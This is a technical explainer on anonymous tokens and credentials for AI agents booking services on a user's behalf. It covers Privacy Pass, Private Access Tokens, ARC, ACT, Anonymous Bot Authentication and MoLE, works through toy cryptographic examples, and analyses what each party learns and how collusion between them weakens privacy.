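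The Privacy Pass architecture doesn't provide for an attester that also runs the client. Davidson and colleagues discuss four ways to divide the roles among companies, and in all four the client is separate from the attester, the issuer and the origin. They say that only the client should be able to connect the user's identifying information with what she does at the origin. When the agent runs in the platform's data centre, the platform can make that connection. Cloudflare's statement that not even the attester can tell which user received a token is true only if someone other than the attester runs the client.

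The booking agent still can't use the tokens to link Dana's physiotherapy booking in March to her dermatology booking in June, but an ordinary signed attestation with fresh random values would prevent this too. A blind signature protects Dana more than an ordinary one only if the issuer is a company separate from the platform. That issuer then can't recognize her tokens, even if it compares records with the booking company. The token also wouldn't show the booking agent which platform had vouched, though the request's network address probably would.

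Keeping the tokens on Dana's phone wouldn't change this. If the phone sent a token to the agent on the server, the platform could log it. If the phone sent the finished request directly to the booking agent, the platform would still know what its model had written for her. To prevent the platform from linking Dana to her request, the agent would have to run on her own device or on a machine the platform can't inspect, or the platform would have to accept her requests without knowing who she is, as Apple does for some of its AI servers.

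Mozilla distinguishes two arrangements for agents that fit this division. In the first, an agent carries its user's own credentials, so the user remains accountable for it and gets no more access than she would have in person. In the second, the company that operates the agent vouches for it, and each site decides whether to accept that. Dana's platform falls under the second arrangement, whichever kind of signature it uses.

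### Vouching for the user but not the request

When the client runs outside the platform, the issuer sees only a blinded number like 3017, so it can't vouch for the content of the request. It can still vouch for the user, because the attester checked her account.

A token's meaning comes from the key that signed it. The issuer announces that it uses a certain key only for clients with, say, a paid account, so a valid signature under that key shows that some client passed the check. Hendrickson and Wood (2026) write in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols with Public Metadata* that a basic token carries one bit of information, valid or not valid. A valid token doesn't prove that the client presenting it is the one that passed, since clients can give tokens away.

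For the same reason, the issuer must never use the key for anything else. If Dana's platform signed blind tokens and ordinary attestations with one key and the same encoding, a user could write an attestation for 7,000 euros, blind it, and submit it as a token request. The platform would sign it without seeing what it said. Denis and colleagues therefore require a separate key. They also mention that a client could prove the hidden message has the proper form with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They leave the design of such proofs to others, but in principle one could show that a hidden price limit is no higher than 70 euros.

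The conflict largely disappears when the platform runs the agent. The platform has already read the request, so blind signing would not hide the content from it, and it can sign an open attestation about that content instead.

#### What a challenge adds

The booking agent can use its challenge to tie a token to a particular occasion. *The Privacy Pass HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Pauly, Valdez and Wood, 2024) gives the challenge four fields: the type of token, the issuer's name, an optional list of services that may accept the token, and an optional 32-byte value called the redemption context. The client hashes the whole challenge and includes the hash in the message it blinds. The booking agent later recomputes the hash and rejects a token made for a different challenge.

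The list of services serves the same purpose as the audience field in Dana's attestation. Without it, a dishonest restaurant service could ask the booking agent for a challenge, pass it to Dana's client as its own, and use her token to make a booking. The list lets the client detect that the challenge names the booking agent but came from the restaurant service, so the client refuses it.

This check can also block a challenge that an honest agent forwards. If the clinic's agent sends the booking agent a challenge that names only the clinic, Dana's client must refuse it when the booking agent passes it on. The clinic can name both companies in the challenge, but Pauly and colleagues allow clients to ignore challenges that name a service other than the one they are connected to.

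The redemption context can stand for a time window, the client's network or a single request. The booking agent could also fill it with a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of Dana's request and a random number. Pauly and colleagues don't list this use, but their format allows it. This would tie the token to one request, as the hash in Dana's attestation does.

Yet the issuer never sees the challenge. The token would show that a client entitled to tokens had obtained one for this request, but not that anyone had compared the request with what Dana approved. If the assistant misread her and asked for twelve sessions, the client would still get a valid token for that request.

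A fresh challenge for every request also prevents the client from fetching tokens in advance. The client must contact the issuer within moments of receiving the challenge, and if few other clients do so at the same time, the issuer and the booking company can match their records by comparing timestamps.

#### What public metadata adds

The issuer can vouch for part of the content if the client shows it that part. Hendrickson and Wood describe tokens with public metadata, a field that the client, attester, issuer and origin can all read. The nonce and the challenge stay hidden from the attester and the issuer. The client proposes the metadata value, and any of the other three can reject it. In the RSA version, the verification key depends on both the metadata and the issuer's public key, so a token issued with "up to 100 euros" fails verification if someone presents it with "up to 1,000 euros".

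An issuer could do the same with a separate key for each value, and Hendrickson and Wood present metadata mainly as a way to avoid managing so many keys. Their document is still a draft. For Dana, the metadata could include the kind of service and a price band, and the platform, as attester, could refuse any value her account doesn't allow.

Every distinction in the metadata divides the users into smaller groups. Suppose 10,000 people fetch tokens from one issuer in a day. If the metadata distinguishes twenty kinds of service and five price bands, there are 100 combinations, with an average of 100 people in each. If it also names one of fifty neighbourhoods, the average falls to two. If it contains a hash of the complete request, every token is different and the issuer can recognize each one. The blinding then no longer protects anyone, and the token amounts to an ordinary signed attestation.

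## Private Access Tokens and AI services that admit unnamed users

A booking company that allows each customer ten requests a month can't enforce the limit with basic Privacy Pass tokens, because it can't tell whether ten tokens came from Dana or from ten strangers. The platform can cap the number of tokens Dana fetches, but that cap applies to all the services she uses combined. Counting only her requests to the booking agent seems to require someone to know both who she is and which service she is using.

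In *Private Access Tokens*, Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues at Google, Fastly, Apple and Cloudflare (2021) described a way to split that knowledge between two companies. They wanted websites to be able to count visitors without using network addresses. A newspaper that gives each reader ten free articles a month, for example, often counts by address, so it loses count of readers who hide theirs. The design has the same four roles as Privacy Pass, although the 2021 draft calls the attester a mediator. The attester knows the user but not the website, the issuer knows the website but not the user, and together they enforce a limit for each user at each website.

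### Counting without knowing what is counted

Suppose Dana's phone runs the client, her platform is the attester, and an independent company is the issuer. The booking company has told the issuer to allow each customer ten tokens a month. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The booking agent sends the phone a challenge that contains its own name, the issuer's name and a fresh random value. It adds two of the issuer's public keys, one for checking this service's tokens and one for encrypting messages to the issuer.
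2. The phone hashes the challenge and blinds the hash. It encrypts the booking agent's name so that only the issuer can read it. It also picks an alias for the booking agent, a random-looking string that it will use whenever it wants a token for that service.
3. The phone sends all this to the platform, which sees Dana's account, the alias and a name it can't read. The platform looks up how many tokens Dana has received under that alias this month, say three.
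4. The platform forwards the blinded hash and the encrypted name to the issuer, along with the number three. It leaves out the alias and everything that identifies Dana.
5. The issuer decrypts the name, finds that the limit is ten, and signs the blinded hash with its key for the booking agent. If the number were ten, it would refuse.
6. The platform raises its count to four and passes the signature to the phone, which removes the blinding and presents the token.

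The phone chooses the alias, so a dishonest user could invent a new one for the booking agent after ten requests and start again from zero. The platform can't read the service's name, so it would treat the new alias as a new service. To prevent this, the platform and the issuer jointly compute a second alias that the user can't choose.

The calculation uses a mathematical group, as VOPRF tokens do. Let $g$ be a fixed element of the group. The phone keeps a long-term secret $x$ and has given the platform the public key $g^x$. The issuer keeps a secret $o$ for the booking agent. For each request, the phone picks a random $b$, tells it only to the platform, and includes $g^{bx}$ in the part that the platform forwards. The issuer applies its secret and returns the result to the platform, which removes $b$:

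$$(g^{bx})^{o} = g^{bxo}, \qquad (g^{bxo})^{1/b} = g^{xo}$$

The result depends only on Dana's secret and the issuer's secret for that service, so it stays the same across requests. If the platform gets the same result under two aliases, it drops the token.

This example uses small numbers to show what each side sees. The arithmetic is modulo 23, with $x = 3$, $o = 5$ and $g = 2$, whose powers repeat every 11 steps.

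- For the first request, the phone picks $b = 7$. The issuer receives $2^{21} \bmod 23 = 12$ and returns $12^5 \bmod 23 = 18$. The platform undoes the 7 by raising 18 to the power 8, since $7 \times 8$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and gets 16.
- For the second, the phone picks $b = 2$. The issuer receives 18 and returns 3. The platform raises 3 to the power 6 and gets 16 again.

The issuer has seen 12 and 18 and can't tell that they came from the same person. The platform has seen 16 twice, so it knows that both requests were for the same service, but not which service.

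A user could reset the count by replacing $x$, so the platform accepts at most one new key per counting period and none in the next period. The phone must also prove that it knows $x$. Otherwise the platform could send requests in Dana's name for one service after another and see which service produced 16.

### Who learns what, and what collusion reveals

In the 2021 draft, the three companies learn the following:

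| | Platform (attester) | Issuer | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's account | Yes | No | No |
| The booking agent's name | No, only an alias | Yes | Yes |
| Which platform vouched | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tokens issued to her for this service | Yes | Yes, as a bare number | Only that she is within the limit |
| What she wants to book | No | No | Yes |

The booking agent has to rely on a platform whose name it never learns. The agent chooses an issuer, and the issuer chooses which platforms to accept. The issuer can't check how carefully a platform identifies its users without learning who those users are, so Hendrickson and colleagues tell it to accept only platforms with a good reputation. They also concede that a person with genuine accounts at several platforms gets a separate allowance through each one, so someone with five accounts could make fifty requests a month instead of ten.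 They expect most people to have few such accounts, which may be good enough for limiting fraud.

Dana's privacy depends on the platform and the issuer not comparing records. The platform might log that her account asked for a fourth token under alias 9b4e at 18:02, while the issuer logs a request for a booking agent's token at the same time. The platform forwards the blinded hash unchanged, so both logs can contain it, and the companies can use it to match their entries exactly. They would then know which services Dana's aliases stand for, including the physiotherapist, the divorce lawyer and the lender. They still wouldn't know what she asked each service, but the names alone reveal a good deal about her. The protocol doesn't prevent this comparison, and Dana can't detect it.

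Hendrickson and colleagues want separate organizations to run the attester and the issuer, because a company that fills both roles can see every service its users visit.

The booking agent and the platform could also collude, by matching the time the agent sent a challenge with Dana's request for a token a moment later. One match proves little on a busy service, but several would single her out. The issuer and the booking agent could link her visits with a special key, as a dishonest issuer could in basic Privacy Pass. If the special key is the encryption key, the platform can detect this by comparing it with the one the issuer publishes.

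A basic Privacy Pass token protects Dana even if its issuer and the receiving service combine their records. The per-service limit weakens this protection, because it makes her depend on two companies not sharing their records. As with basic tokens, the client has to run outside the platform; otherwise the platform already knows what the alias stands for.

### The later drafts

*Private Access Tokens and Privacy Pass Architecture* (Valdez, December 2021) presented a plan to merge the design into Privacy Pass. The attester, previously only implicit in Privacy Pass, became a separate role. According to the IETF working group's document list, *Privacy Pass (privacypass)*, three documents replaced the 2021 draft. Two of them, one on the challenge format and one on basic tokens, became proposed standards in June 2024. The third contained the per-service limit.

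The third document, *Rate-Limited Token Issuance Protocol* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024), changes who applies the limit. The issuer returns the service's limit with the signature, and the platform withholds the signature if Dana has reached that limit. This removes a leak, because the issuer no longer receives a count. Under the old design, an issuer that saw the counts 41, 42 and 43 in quick succession for one service could guess that they belonged to one person.

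But now the platform learns the limit. If only one service allows 37 requests a month, the platform can identify the service from that number. Hendrickson and colleagues therefore advise issuers to serve many websites and to give many of them the same limit. If an issuer serves only two websites, one that people visit daily and one that they visit twice a year, the platform can probably also tell them apart by their patterns of use.

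Under either version, a dishonest platform can let its users exceed the limit, by reporting a false count in the first or ignoring the limit in the second. The issuer can also report a higher limit than the website chose, and the platform can't detect this.

The 2024 draft expired without becoming a standard. *privacypass* (2024), a summary of a working group meeting that July, records concerns about the draft's complexity and a discussion of whether to revise it, try other cryptography or abandon it. IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, slides for a later meeting, lists three faults in the draft: privacy fails if the parties collude, the attester learns more than it should, and every token still needs its own exchange with the issuer. The slides propose a new credential to replace the draft. Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood (2026) published its latest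 version in March, under the same title as the slides. On 22 July the group stopped work on this credential too, because it had not found an attractive version whose unlinkability would survive quantum computers.

### What Apple's tokens assert

Apple announced support for Private Access Tokens in June 2022, for iOS 16 and macOS 13. Cloudflare's post about the launch, *Private Access Tokens* (Tatoris and Guerreiro), presents the tokens as a way to spare people CAPTCHAs. When someone using Safari on an iPhone opens a website behind Cloudflare, Cloudflare asks the browser for a token. The browser contacts Apple's attester, which checks the device and asks Cloudflare's issuer for a token. The browser hands the token to Cloudflare, which then skips the CAPTCHA.

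Much as the 2021 draft intended, Apple examines the device without learning which website the person is visiting, and Cloudflare knows the website without seeing the device data. Tatoris and Guerreiro add that Apple doesn't learn the network address either. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the browser contacts Apple's attester, since a direct connection would normally reveal the address. By July 2022, Fastly was also providing an issuer, and early test versions were producing about 35,000 tokens a day, according to IETF (2022).

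Before it approves a token request, Apple, acting as the attester, examines certificates in the device's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware, and verifies that the user's account is in good standing, according to the company as quoted in Packet Storm's *Apple's iOS 16 will give you an alternative to irritating CAPTCHA tests*. Apple can also limit how many tokens a device gets. Mozilla describes a limited batch of one-time tokens that Apple renews, which seems to be a cap on the user as a whole, whereas the 2021 draft specifies a separate count for each website.

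A valid token therefore shows that some genuine Apple device with an acceptable account obtained it. Apple's *Challenge* (2022), which invites developers to try the tokens, refers to requests from "legitimate devices". Tatoris and Guerreiro go further and write that visitors can prove they are human. Neither of Apple's two checks tests whether a person is using the device, so a program that controls a real iPhone could presumably pass both.

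The difference matters more for a booking than for a web page. Unlike Dana's signed attestation, a device token doesn't show what she approved. If a thief takes her unlocked phone and books twelve sessions, the device is still genuine and her account is still in good standing. The token would help the booking agent block only software running without an approved device.

That software may include Dana's own assistant. If it runs in a data centre, it has no access to the Secure Enclave in her phone, so it can't pass Apple's check itself. Her phone would have to fetch the token and send it to the assistant. The booking agent would then receive proof of a genuine phone from a program that isn't running on that phone. The check also excludes people who don't own approved hardware, which is Mozilla's main objection to it.

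### AI services that accept a token

An AI service can also use tokens to admit its own customers, so that the servers answering a question don't learn which customer asked it. Mozilla reports that Apple uses Privacy Pass to authenticate users of Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests too demanding for a phone, without linking their activity to their identity. Apple does the same for Private Relay, which hides people's network addresses while they browse. Kagi, a search company, uses Privacy Pass for private search, and Google's Chrome uses it for a feature that hides network addresses behind two relays.

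To ask a question, the user's software sends a token instead of logging in. It obtained the token earlier by proving that the user has an account. Hendrickson and colleagues planned for this use in 2021. Their example was a group of news or video sites that admit each other's subscribers, with no limit on the number of tokens.

This works even when one company checks the account, signs the token and answers the question, as long as the user's own device blinds the token. The company has Dana's name in its records, but it can't link the token to that name.

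If Dana's phone fetches tokens from a network address and sends a question from the same address an hour later, the AI company can connect the two without breaking any cryptography. A relay run by someone else can prevent this. The phone encrypts the question for the AI server and sends it to the relay, which sees the phone's address but can't read the question. The server can read the question but sees only the relay's address. Dana must then trust the relay's operator and the AI company not to compare records, much as she had to trust the platform and the issuer in the 2021 draft.

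These deployments show that a consumer service can work without a name on each request. They are weaker evidence that one company would accept another's unnamed users. Mozilla attributes their success partly to the small number of companies involved, which agreed in advance on who would issue tokens and who would accept them. In Private Cloud Compute, Apple vouches for its own customers to its own servers, so if it approves an abuser, it wastes its own computing time and can tighten its own checks. If Dana's platform approves someone who reserves forty physiotherapy slots and never turns up, the clinic loses the money and has no control over the platform's checks.

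Apple's arrangement with Cloudflare is closer to Dana's case, because Cloudflare accepts Apple's word about people it can't identify. But Cloudflare risks little. If Apple is wrong about a visitor, a bot gets past one CAPTCHA, and the website can still apply its other defences.

An assistant that admits Dana by token could still vouch for her booking. It reads her request, so it can sign a statement that an eligible user approved one session at up to 70 euros. It could also state that she has a valid payment method, if the issuer reserves one signing key for customers who have one. But a trace reference in that statement would lead only to a spent token, so if Dana missed the appointment, the assistant's operator couldn't find out whom to charge.

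## Anonymous credentials built for repeated requests by agents

With Privacy Pass, an assistant that makes a thousand requests for Dana needs a thousand signed tokens. With an anonymous credential, her software gets a single signed object in one exchange with the issuer and then makes the thousand tokens itself. No service can tell that two of them came from the same credential.

Her software sends a proof that it holds a credential, not the credential itself. The proof looks different each time, because a service that received the same signed data twice would recognise it. According to Cloudflare, these credentials also let the client decide after issuance which service a token is for, and let the issuer set an expiry date that doesn't depend on when it changes its key.

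### Proving something without showing it

A simple zero-knowledge proof shows that someone knows a secret number without revealing it. As before, the arithmetic is modulo 23, with $g = 2$, whose powers repeat every 11 steps. Dana's phone stores a secret $x = 3$, and the booking agent has $Y = 2^3 = 8$.

- The phone picks a random $t = 5$ and sends $A = 2^5 \bmod 23 = 9$.
- The booking agent replies with a random challenge, $c = 4$.
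- The phone sends $s = t - cx \bmod 11$. Here $5 - 12 = -7$, which is 4 modulo 11.
- The agent computes $2^s \times Y^c \bmod 23 = 2^4 \times 8^4 \bmod 23 = 9$. This equals $A$, so it accepts.

A phone without $x$ could prepare an answer to only one challenge for a given $A$, because anyone who can answer two different challenges for the same $A$ can work out $x$ from the answers. The agent would choose that challenge about one time in eleven in this example, but practically never in a real system, which has roughly $2^{252}$ possible challenges.

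The agent learns nothing about $x$ because it could have written the whole exchange by itself, picking $s = 4$ and $c = 4$ first and then computing the $A$ that fits them. The phone can't do this in a live exchange, because it has to commit to $A$ before it sees the challenge. To fit the proof into one message, the phone computes the challenge as a hash of $A$ and the other public values, as the VOPRF issuer does.

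The same method works for several secrets that together satisfy an equation. Both credentials that Cloudflare considers for agents, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials and Anonymous Credit Tokens, rely on it.

### Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials

An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) lets its holder make a fixed number of unlinkable requests. The scheme in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) ties each use to the client's secret and to public information such as the name of the service.

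The client holds a secret number $m$ and an authentication code that the issuer computed on $m$ without seeing it. Suppose the credential allows $N$ uses. For use number $i$, counted from 0 to $N-1$, the client hashes the name of the service to a group element $T$ and computes a tag:

$$\tau = T^{1/(m+i)}$$

It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer certified the $m$ inside it. The service checks the proof, checks that $i$ is below $N$, and looks for the tag in its list of used tags. If the tag is new, the service adds it to the list and accepts the request. It sends nothing back to the credential.

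Suppose $m = 3$ and $N = 3$, and the booking agent's name hashes to 13. The three tags are then 18, 12 and 3. For a fourth request, the client would have to reuse a number. Reusing number 1, for example, would produce 12, which is already on the list. If a restaurant service's name hashes to 16, its tags are 9, 2 and 8. In a group of realistic size, the two companies can't tell that both sets of tags were computed from the same $m$. Dana therefore gets $N$ requests at each service from one credential, which Privacy Pass tokens can't safely provide.

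In the version Cloudflare measured, the client didn't prove that a hidden number lay within a range, so the service had to see $i$ to check it. If a client counted upwards, the service could easily guess that requests 41 and 42 came from the same person, so the client should use the numbers in random order.

ARC allows simultaneous requests. For example, Dana's assistant can ask the booking agent about ten neighbourhoods at once by computing ten tags and sending them together. However, the Privacy Pass working group dropped ARC in July 2026, and the IETF now lists both the protocol draft and the cryptography draft by Yun and colleagues as expired and dead.

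### Anonymous Credit Tokens

An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) holds a balance that the service can change without seeing it. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes credits that a client spends anonymously with the issuer that granted them.

ACT hides the counter from the service so that the service can't use it to recognise a user. Cloudflare illustrates the risk with a simpler scheme that leaves the counter visible. The client shows a signed counter with each request, and the service checks that it is above zero, lowers it by one and signs the new value. The service can give Dana an unusual value, such as 8,317, and recognise her when 8,316 comes back.

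Suppose the booking company grants Dana's phone 12 credits and charges 3 for a search:

1. The phone reveals the credential's one-time number, which the company has never seen before, and states that it is spending 3 credits.
2. It proves in zero knowledge that the company issued a credential with this number and that the hidden balance covers the charge.
3. The company checks the proof and records the one-time number, so nobody can spend the same credential again.
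4. The company returns the material for a new credential with the remaining credits. It may add a refund, for instance if the search needed little computing.
5. The phone completes the new credential, which has a new one-time number that the company doesn't know yet.

The company can subtract from a balance it can't see because the phone stores the balance $b$ in a commitment, $C = g^b h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are fixed group elements and $r$ is a random number that hides $b$. Dividing $C$ by $g^3$ gives a commitment to $b - 3$ with the same $r$, so the company can deduct 3 without learning $b$.

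The phone still has to show that the remainder isn't negative. It writes the remainder, 9, in binary as 1001. It then proves that each hidden digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits, weighted by place value, add up to the committed value: $8 \times 1 + 4 \times 0 + 2 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 9$. If Dana had only 2 credits, the remainder would be $-1$, which in a real group is the same as a number with about 76 decimal digits. For balances below 1,024, the proof allows only ten binary digits, so a number that large doesn't fit.

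In *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Schlesinger prefers ACT to ARC because only one request can use a credential at a time, the issuer can withdraw the credential by withholding the refund, and each session can have its own limit. He reports that Cloudflare and Google are exploring ACT to limit the request rates of AI agents. Allowing only one request at a time makes a limit easier to enforce, but it also means that an assistant with one credential has to search ten neighbourhoods, for example, one after another.

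The company's reply can also get lost. If the connection fails after the company has recorded the one-time number, Dana's phone has used up the old credential and has no new one. *Privacy Pass Reverse Flow* (Meunier, 2026), a draft on services that return new credentials with their replies, allows the client to resend the same token and the same request for a new credential. The company then has to answer the repeat instead of refusing it, as with a resent booking request.

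### What a thousand uses cost

Cloudflare measured both designs with credentials that allow up to 1,000 uses:

| | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Server's time to issue | 1.35 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Data exchanged to issue | 672 bytes | 317 bytes |
| Client's time per presentation | 0.74 ms | 1.74 ms |
| Size of presentation | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |
| Server's time per presentation | 0.74 ms | 1.79 ms |
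| Server's reply | None | 141 bytes |
| Client's time to update | None | 0.51 ms |

A server can issue one ARC credential in about a seventieth of the time it needs to issue 1,000 VOPRF tokens. ACT presentations are larger than ARC presentations because they contain the proof about the binary digits.

The advantage shrinks as the client makes more requests with the credential. If it makes all 1,000, the server spends about 0.74 seconds issuing and checking an ARC credential and 1.8 seconds on an ACT credential, compared with 0.16 seconds for a thousand VOPRF tokens. Cloudflare's conclusion that tokens currently take less server time holds only for VOPRF, since a thousand blind RSA tokens take 2.7 seconds by its own figures. If Dana makes fewer than about 140 of her 1,000 permitted requests, ARC takes less server time than even VOPRF, because the server doesn't sign tokens that she never spends.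 For ACT, the threshold is about 57 requests.

None of these amounts matters much compared with the resources needed to run a language model. Cloudflare attributes the interest in credentials more to the limits of single-use tokens than to efficiency.

Cloudflare also tried ACT with the Model Context Protocol, using an example in which a pizzeria's server offers agents two tools. One issues a credential good for three requests, and the other spends a credit and fetches the menu. Cloudflare suggests that the server could require a login or the solution to a computing puzzle before it issues a credential. The trial shows that ACT works through ordinary tool calls. It doesn't show how a model would manage its credits, because the engineers called the tools by hand from a testing program, or how well the system would hide a user from another company, because one server provided both tools.

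### Why the issuer and the service need the same key

ARC and ACT use authentication codes instead of ordinary signatures. As with VOPRF tokens, checking one takes the issuer's private key.

In a simplified form of ARC's code, the issuer's private key consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The code on $m$ is a pair $(U, V)$ in which

$$V = U^{a+bm}$$

With $a = 4$, $b = 2$ and $m = 3$, the exponent is 10, so $U = 2$ gives $V = 2^{10} \bmod 23 = 12$. The client can raise both numbers to the same random power, say 5, to get $(9, 18)$, which looks unrelated to $(2, 12)$ but also fits the formula, since $9^{10} \bmod 23 = 18$. The client uses a new power each time and keeps $m$ hidden inside its zero-knowledge proof. The service needs $a$ and $b$ to check a pair, and anyone who has them can make a valid pair for any $m$. ACT uses a different formula with the same consequence.

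As a result, only websites behind Cloudflare can accept a credential that Cloudflare issues. If Dana's platform issued ARC credentials, every receiver would need the platform's private key and could forge credentials that the others would accept.

Anyone can check some versions, but these take more computation. Cloudflare mentions BBS signatures, which need the extra computation for a kind of arithmetic called pairings. Rescorla and Barnes decide against the related BBS+ credentials because of the pairings and because they see no obvious way to make the credentials safe against quantum computers. They instead let each service issue its own credentials, so the vouching party has to convince the service only once.

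### Anonymous Bot Authentication

Applied to Dana, with her platform as attester and her own software as client, their design works like this:

1. The platform checks Dana's account and gives her software an attestation, an ordinary signed token in a compact binary format.
2. Her software contacts the booking company for the first time. It sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid attestation from this platform, but not the attestation itself.
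3. The proof comes with a nullifier, a value tied to the booking company's domain name and the current time window. The company refuses the request if it has seen this nullifier before.
4. The company issues an ARC credential, with a limit that it sets for all users of that platform.
5. Her software uses the ARC credential for each request until it reaches the limit.

The proof in step 2 has to cover a complete signature check, so it needs a system that can prove the result of almost any computation. Rescorla and Barnes propose one called Longfellow. It is much slower than the specialised proofs in ARC, but Dana's software uses it only once per service and time window.

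The nullifier stops Dana from collecting a second ARC credential from the booking company in the same window, because it stays the same throughout the window even though each proof she makes is different. It also depends on the domain name, so the restaurant service receives an unrelated value. It works like the per-service pseudonyms a platform can compute, except that it changes with every window and Dana's software computes it without telling the platform which service it is for.

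This gives the booking company a limit per user, as the rate-limited version of Private Access Tokens did, but Dana no longer depends on two companies keeping their records apart. Rescorla and Barnes require that the attester and the service can't link the attestation to its use, but they don't specify which secret goes into the nullifier. If the platform knew every input to the nullifier, it could compute Dana's nullifier for the booking company and look for it in the company's list. The client therefore has to contribute a secret that the platform never sees.

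The proof can also hide which of several equivalent platforms vouched for Dana, provided the service gives all of them the same limit. The draft is inconsistent about whether a service that is its own attester needs the zero-knowledge proof. Rescorla and Barnes call the proof especially important in that case, but elsewhere write that such a service can leave it out. Without the proof, the service would know which of its registered clients had obtained credentials, although ARC would still keep it from linking those clients to requests.

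Rescorla and Barnes describe their draft as an early proposal that has not had significant security analysis. It expires on 10 October 2026 unless they revise it. The draft builds on ARC, which no longer has a working group, but it allows other constructions. Since the booking company both issues and accepts the credentials, it could probably give each approved client a batch of VOPRF tokens instead.

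### Private Access Control Tokens

In June 2026 Mozilla outlined a similar division for the open web, under the name Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). PACT came out of a workshop with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others. A company that already knows a user, perhaps because she pays for a subscription, acts as an Anchor and issues tokens called Endorsements to her software. A Moderator controls access to one or more websites. It accepts an Endorsement from any Anchor it trusts and in return issues a Credential that the software uses for its visits. A website can be its own Moderator.

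The Credential contains a hidden state, such as an ACT balance, that the Moderator can raise after good behaviour and lower after bad. In Anonymous Bot Authentication, by contrast, the service fixes the limit when it issues the credential. The Moderator can also use one Credential for several websites, so a user who behaves well on one site gets better access to the others. Someone without a suitable Endorsement can still get a first Credential by solving a CAPTCHA or creating an account.

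The company that operates an agent can run its own Anchor, so Dana's platform could issue Endorsements for the booking company to accept. PACT hides which of the Moderator's accepted Anchors vouched for a user, because an Anchor's name may reveal where the user has an account. If the booking company accepts twenty Anchors, it learns only that one of them vouched for Dana. Since it can't tell which one, it has to give every newcomer the same starting access, and Mozilla expects the weakest Anchor to determine that level. A platform that checks its users carefully therefore gains no advantage at this stage over one that doesn't, although Mozilla proposes aggregate scores so that Moderators can drop bad Anchors.

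#### The drafts of July 2026

Mozilla promised specifications for PACT. On 6 July, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) described a system with the same Anchors, Moderators, Endorsements and Credentials as PACT in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*. The three work at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, and Jackson also wrote Mozilla's post on PACT, so MoLE is very likely the same project under a new name.

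Delegated agents are one of the main uses for these credentials. An agent can present its user's Credential, and the Moderator can't tell from the Credential alone whether the agent or the user is acting. If the agent misbehaves, the Moderator can reduce the user's standing without learning her name. Agents can also have their own pool of Anchors and Credentials, which lets a website treat them differently from people. A small pool provides little anonymity, and a Moderator that trusts only one Anchor always knows which Anchor vouched for the user.

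*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a companion draft, proposes two ways to hide the Anchor. One combines a new kind of blind signature with a proof that the Endorsement fits one of the accepted keys. Such a proof relies on the fact that anyone who chooses the challenge can invent a convincing exchange. If there are three Anchors, Dana's software chooses challenges for the two that didn't endorse her and invents those exchanges. The three challenges must add up to a total that her software can't control, so the first two determine the third, which the software can answer only with a real Endorsement. The Moderator checks all three exchanges but can't tell which two were invented, so it doesn't learn which Anchor endorsed Dana.

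The other way uses Longfellow to prove that the user holds an existing document, such as a digital driving licence, from one of several issuers. The nullifier depends on a secret in the document and on the time period, but not on the Moderator. As drafted, two Moderators with the same time periods would receive the same nullifier from Dana and could tell that they share a user. Rescorla and Barnes avoid this by including the domain name in the nullifier's inputs.

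Schlesinger and colleagues offer ACT and two arrangements of ordinary Privacy Pass tokens for Credentials, and leave ARC out. Only ACT meets all their architecture's requirements. With the other two, the Moderator can't be sure that an update applies to the Credential that the client presented, so a user with one good Credential and one bad one could move an update from one to the other.

Much of this is unfinished. The blind signature has a placeholder name and no complete specification, and it is not yet settled how ACT's spending and refunds should express a Moderator's rules. The architecture also excludes detailed authorization policies, so a Credential can show that Dana is in good standing with the booking company, but not that she approved one session at up to 70 euros.

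### Proving that one request satisfies a policy

A signed attestation can show what Dana approved, but it also reveals her limit of 70 euros to the booking agent. A clinic that normally charges 55 euros could learn the limit and ask for 70. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a quoted price is within her limit without revealing the limit.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* proposes proofs of this kind for individual requests. The verifier receives a public statement

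$$x = (id,\ h_q,\ h_c,\ p,\ n,\ t)$$

Here $id$ identifies the agent, $h_q$ is a hash of the request, $h_c$ is a hash of the circumstances, $p$ identifies the version of the policy, $n$ is a one-time number and $t$ is a time. The prover shows that it knows the secret behind $id$, a request that hashes to $h_q$ and circumstances that hash to $h_c$. It also shows that the request and circumstances, together with some private attributes, satisfy the policy. For Dana, the policy could require that the price not exceed the limit, which would be a private attribute. The verifier separately checks that $n$ is new and that $t$ is recent.

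The two researchers built a smaller version that leaves out the circumstances and the policy identifier. It uses Groth16, a proof system that turns the statement into a fixed set of equations. Theirs has 531. They ran it 20 times on a desktop computer:

| Step | Average |
|---|---|
| Preparing the private inputs | 62 ms |
| Making the proof | 352 ms |
| Checking the proof | 309 ms |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes |

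Each timing includes program startup, so a server that kept the program running would be faster. Even with startup included, three quarters of a second per booking would hardly bother Dana, but the delay would add up for an agent that needed a proof for every tool call.

The measured circuit probably does less than the description suggests. The researchers include a SHA-256 hash of the agent's plan in what the proof establishes. But a standard SHA-256 calculation takes tens of thousands of equations in a system like this, so it can't fit into the circuit's 531. Presumably the program computes the hash beforehand and enters the result into the circuit. The proof would then be tied to a particular hash, but it wouldn't show that the plan that produced the hash satisfies the policy. A circuit that showed this would take longer to prove.

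The general design also has a gap, because it doesn't require anyone to have signed the private attributes. Dana's assistant could enter a limit of 7,000 euros, and the proof would still be valid. Rescorla and Barnes's proof doesn't have this problem because it covers both an attestation and the attester's signature on it. Combining the two would let the assistant prove that the price is within a limit the platform signed. The public $id$ would also have to change with each request, or services could use it to link the requests.

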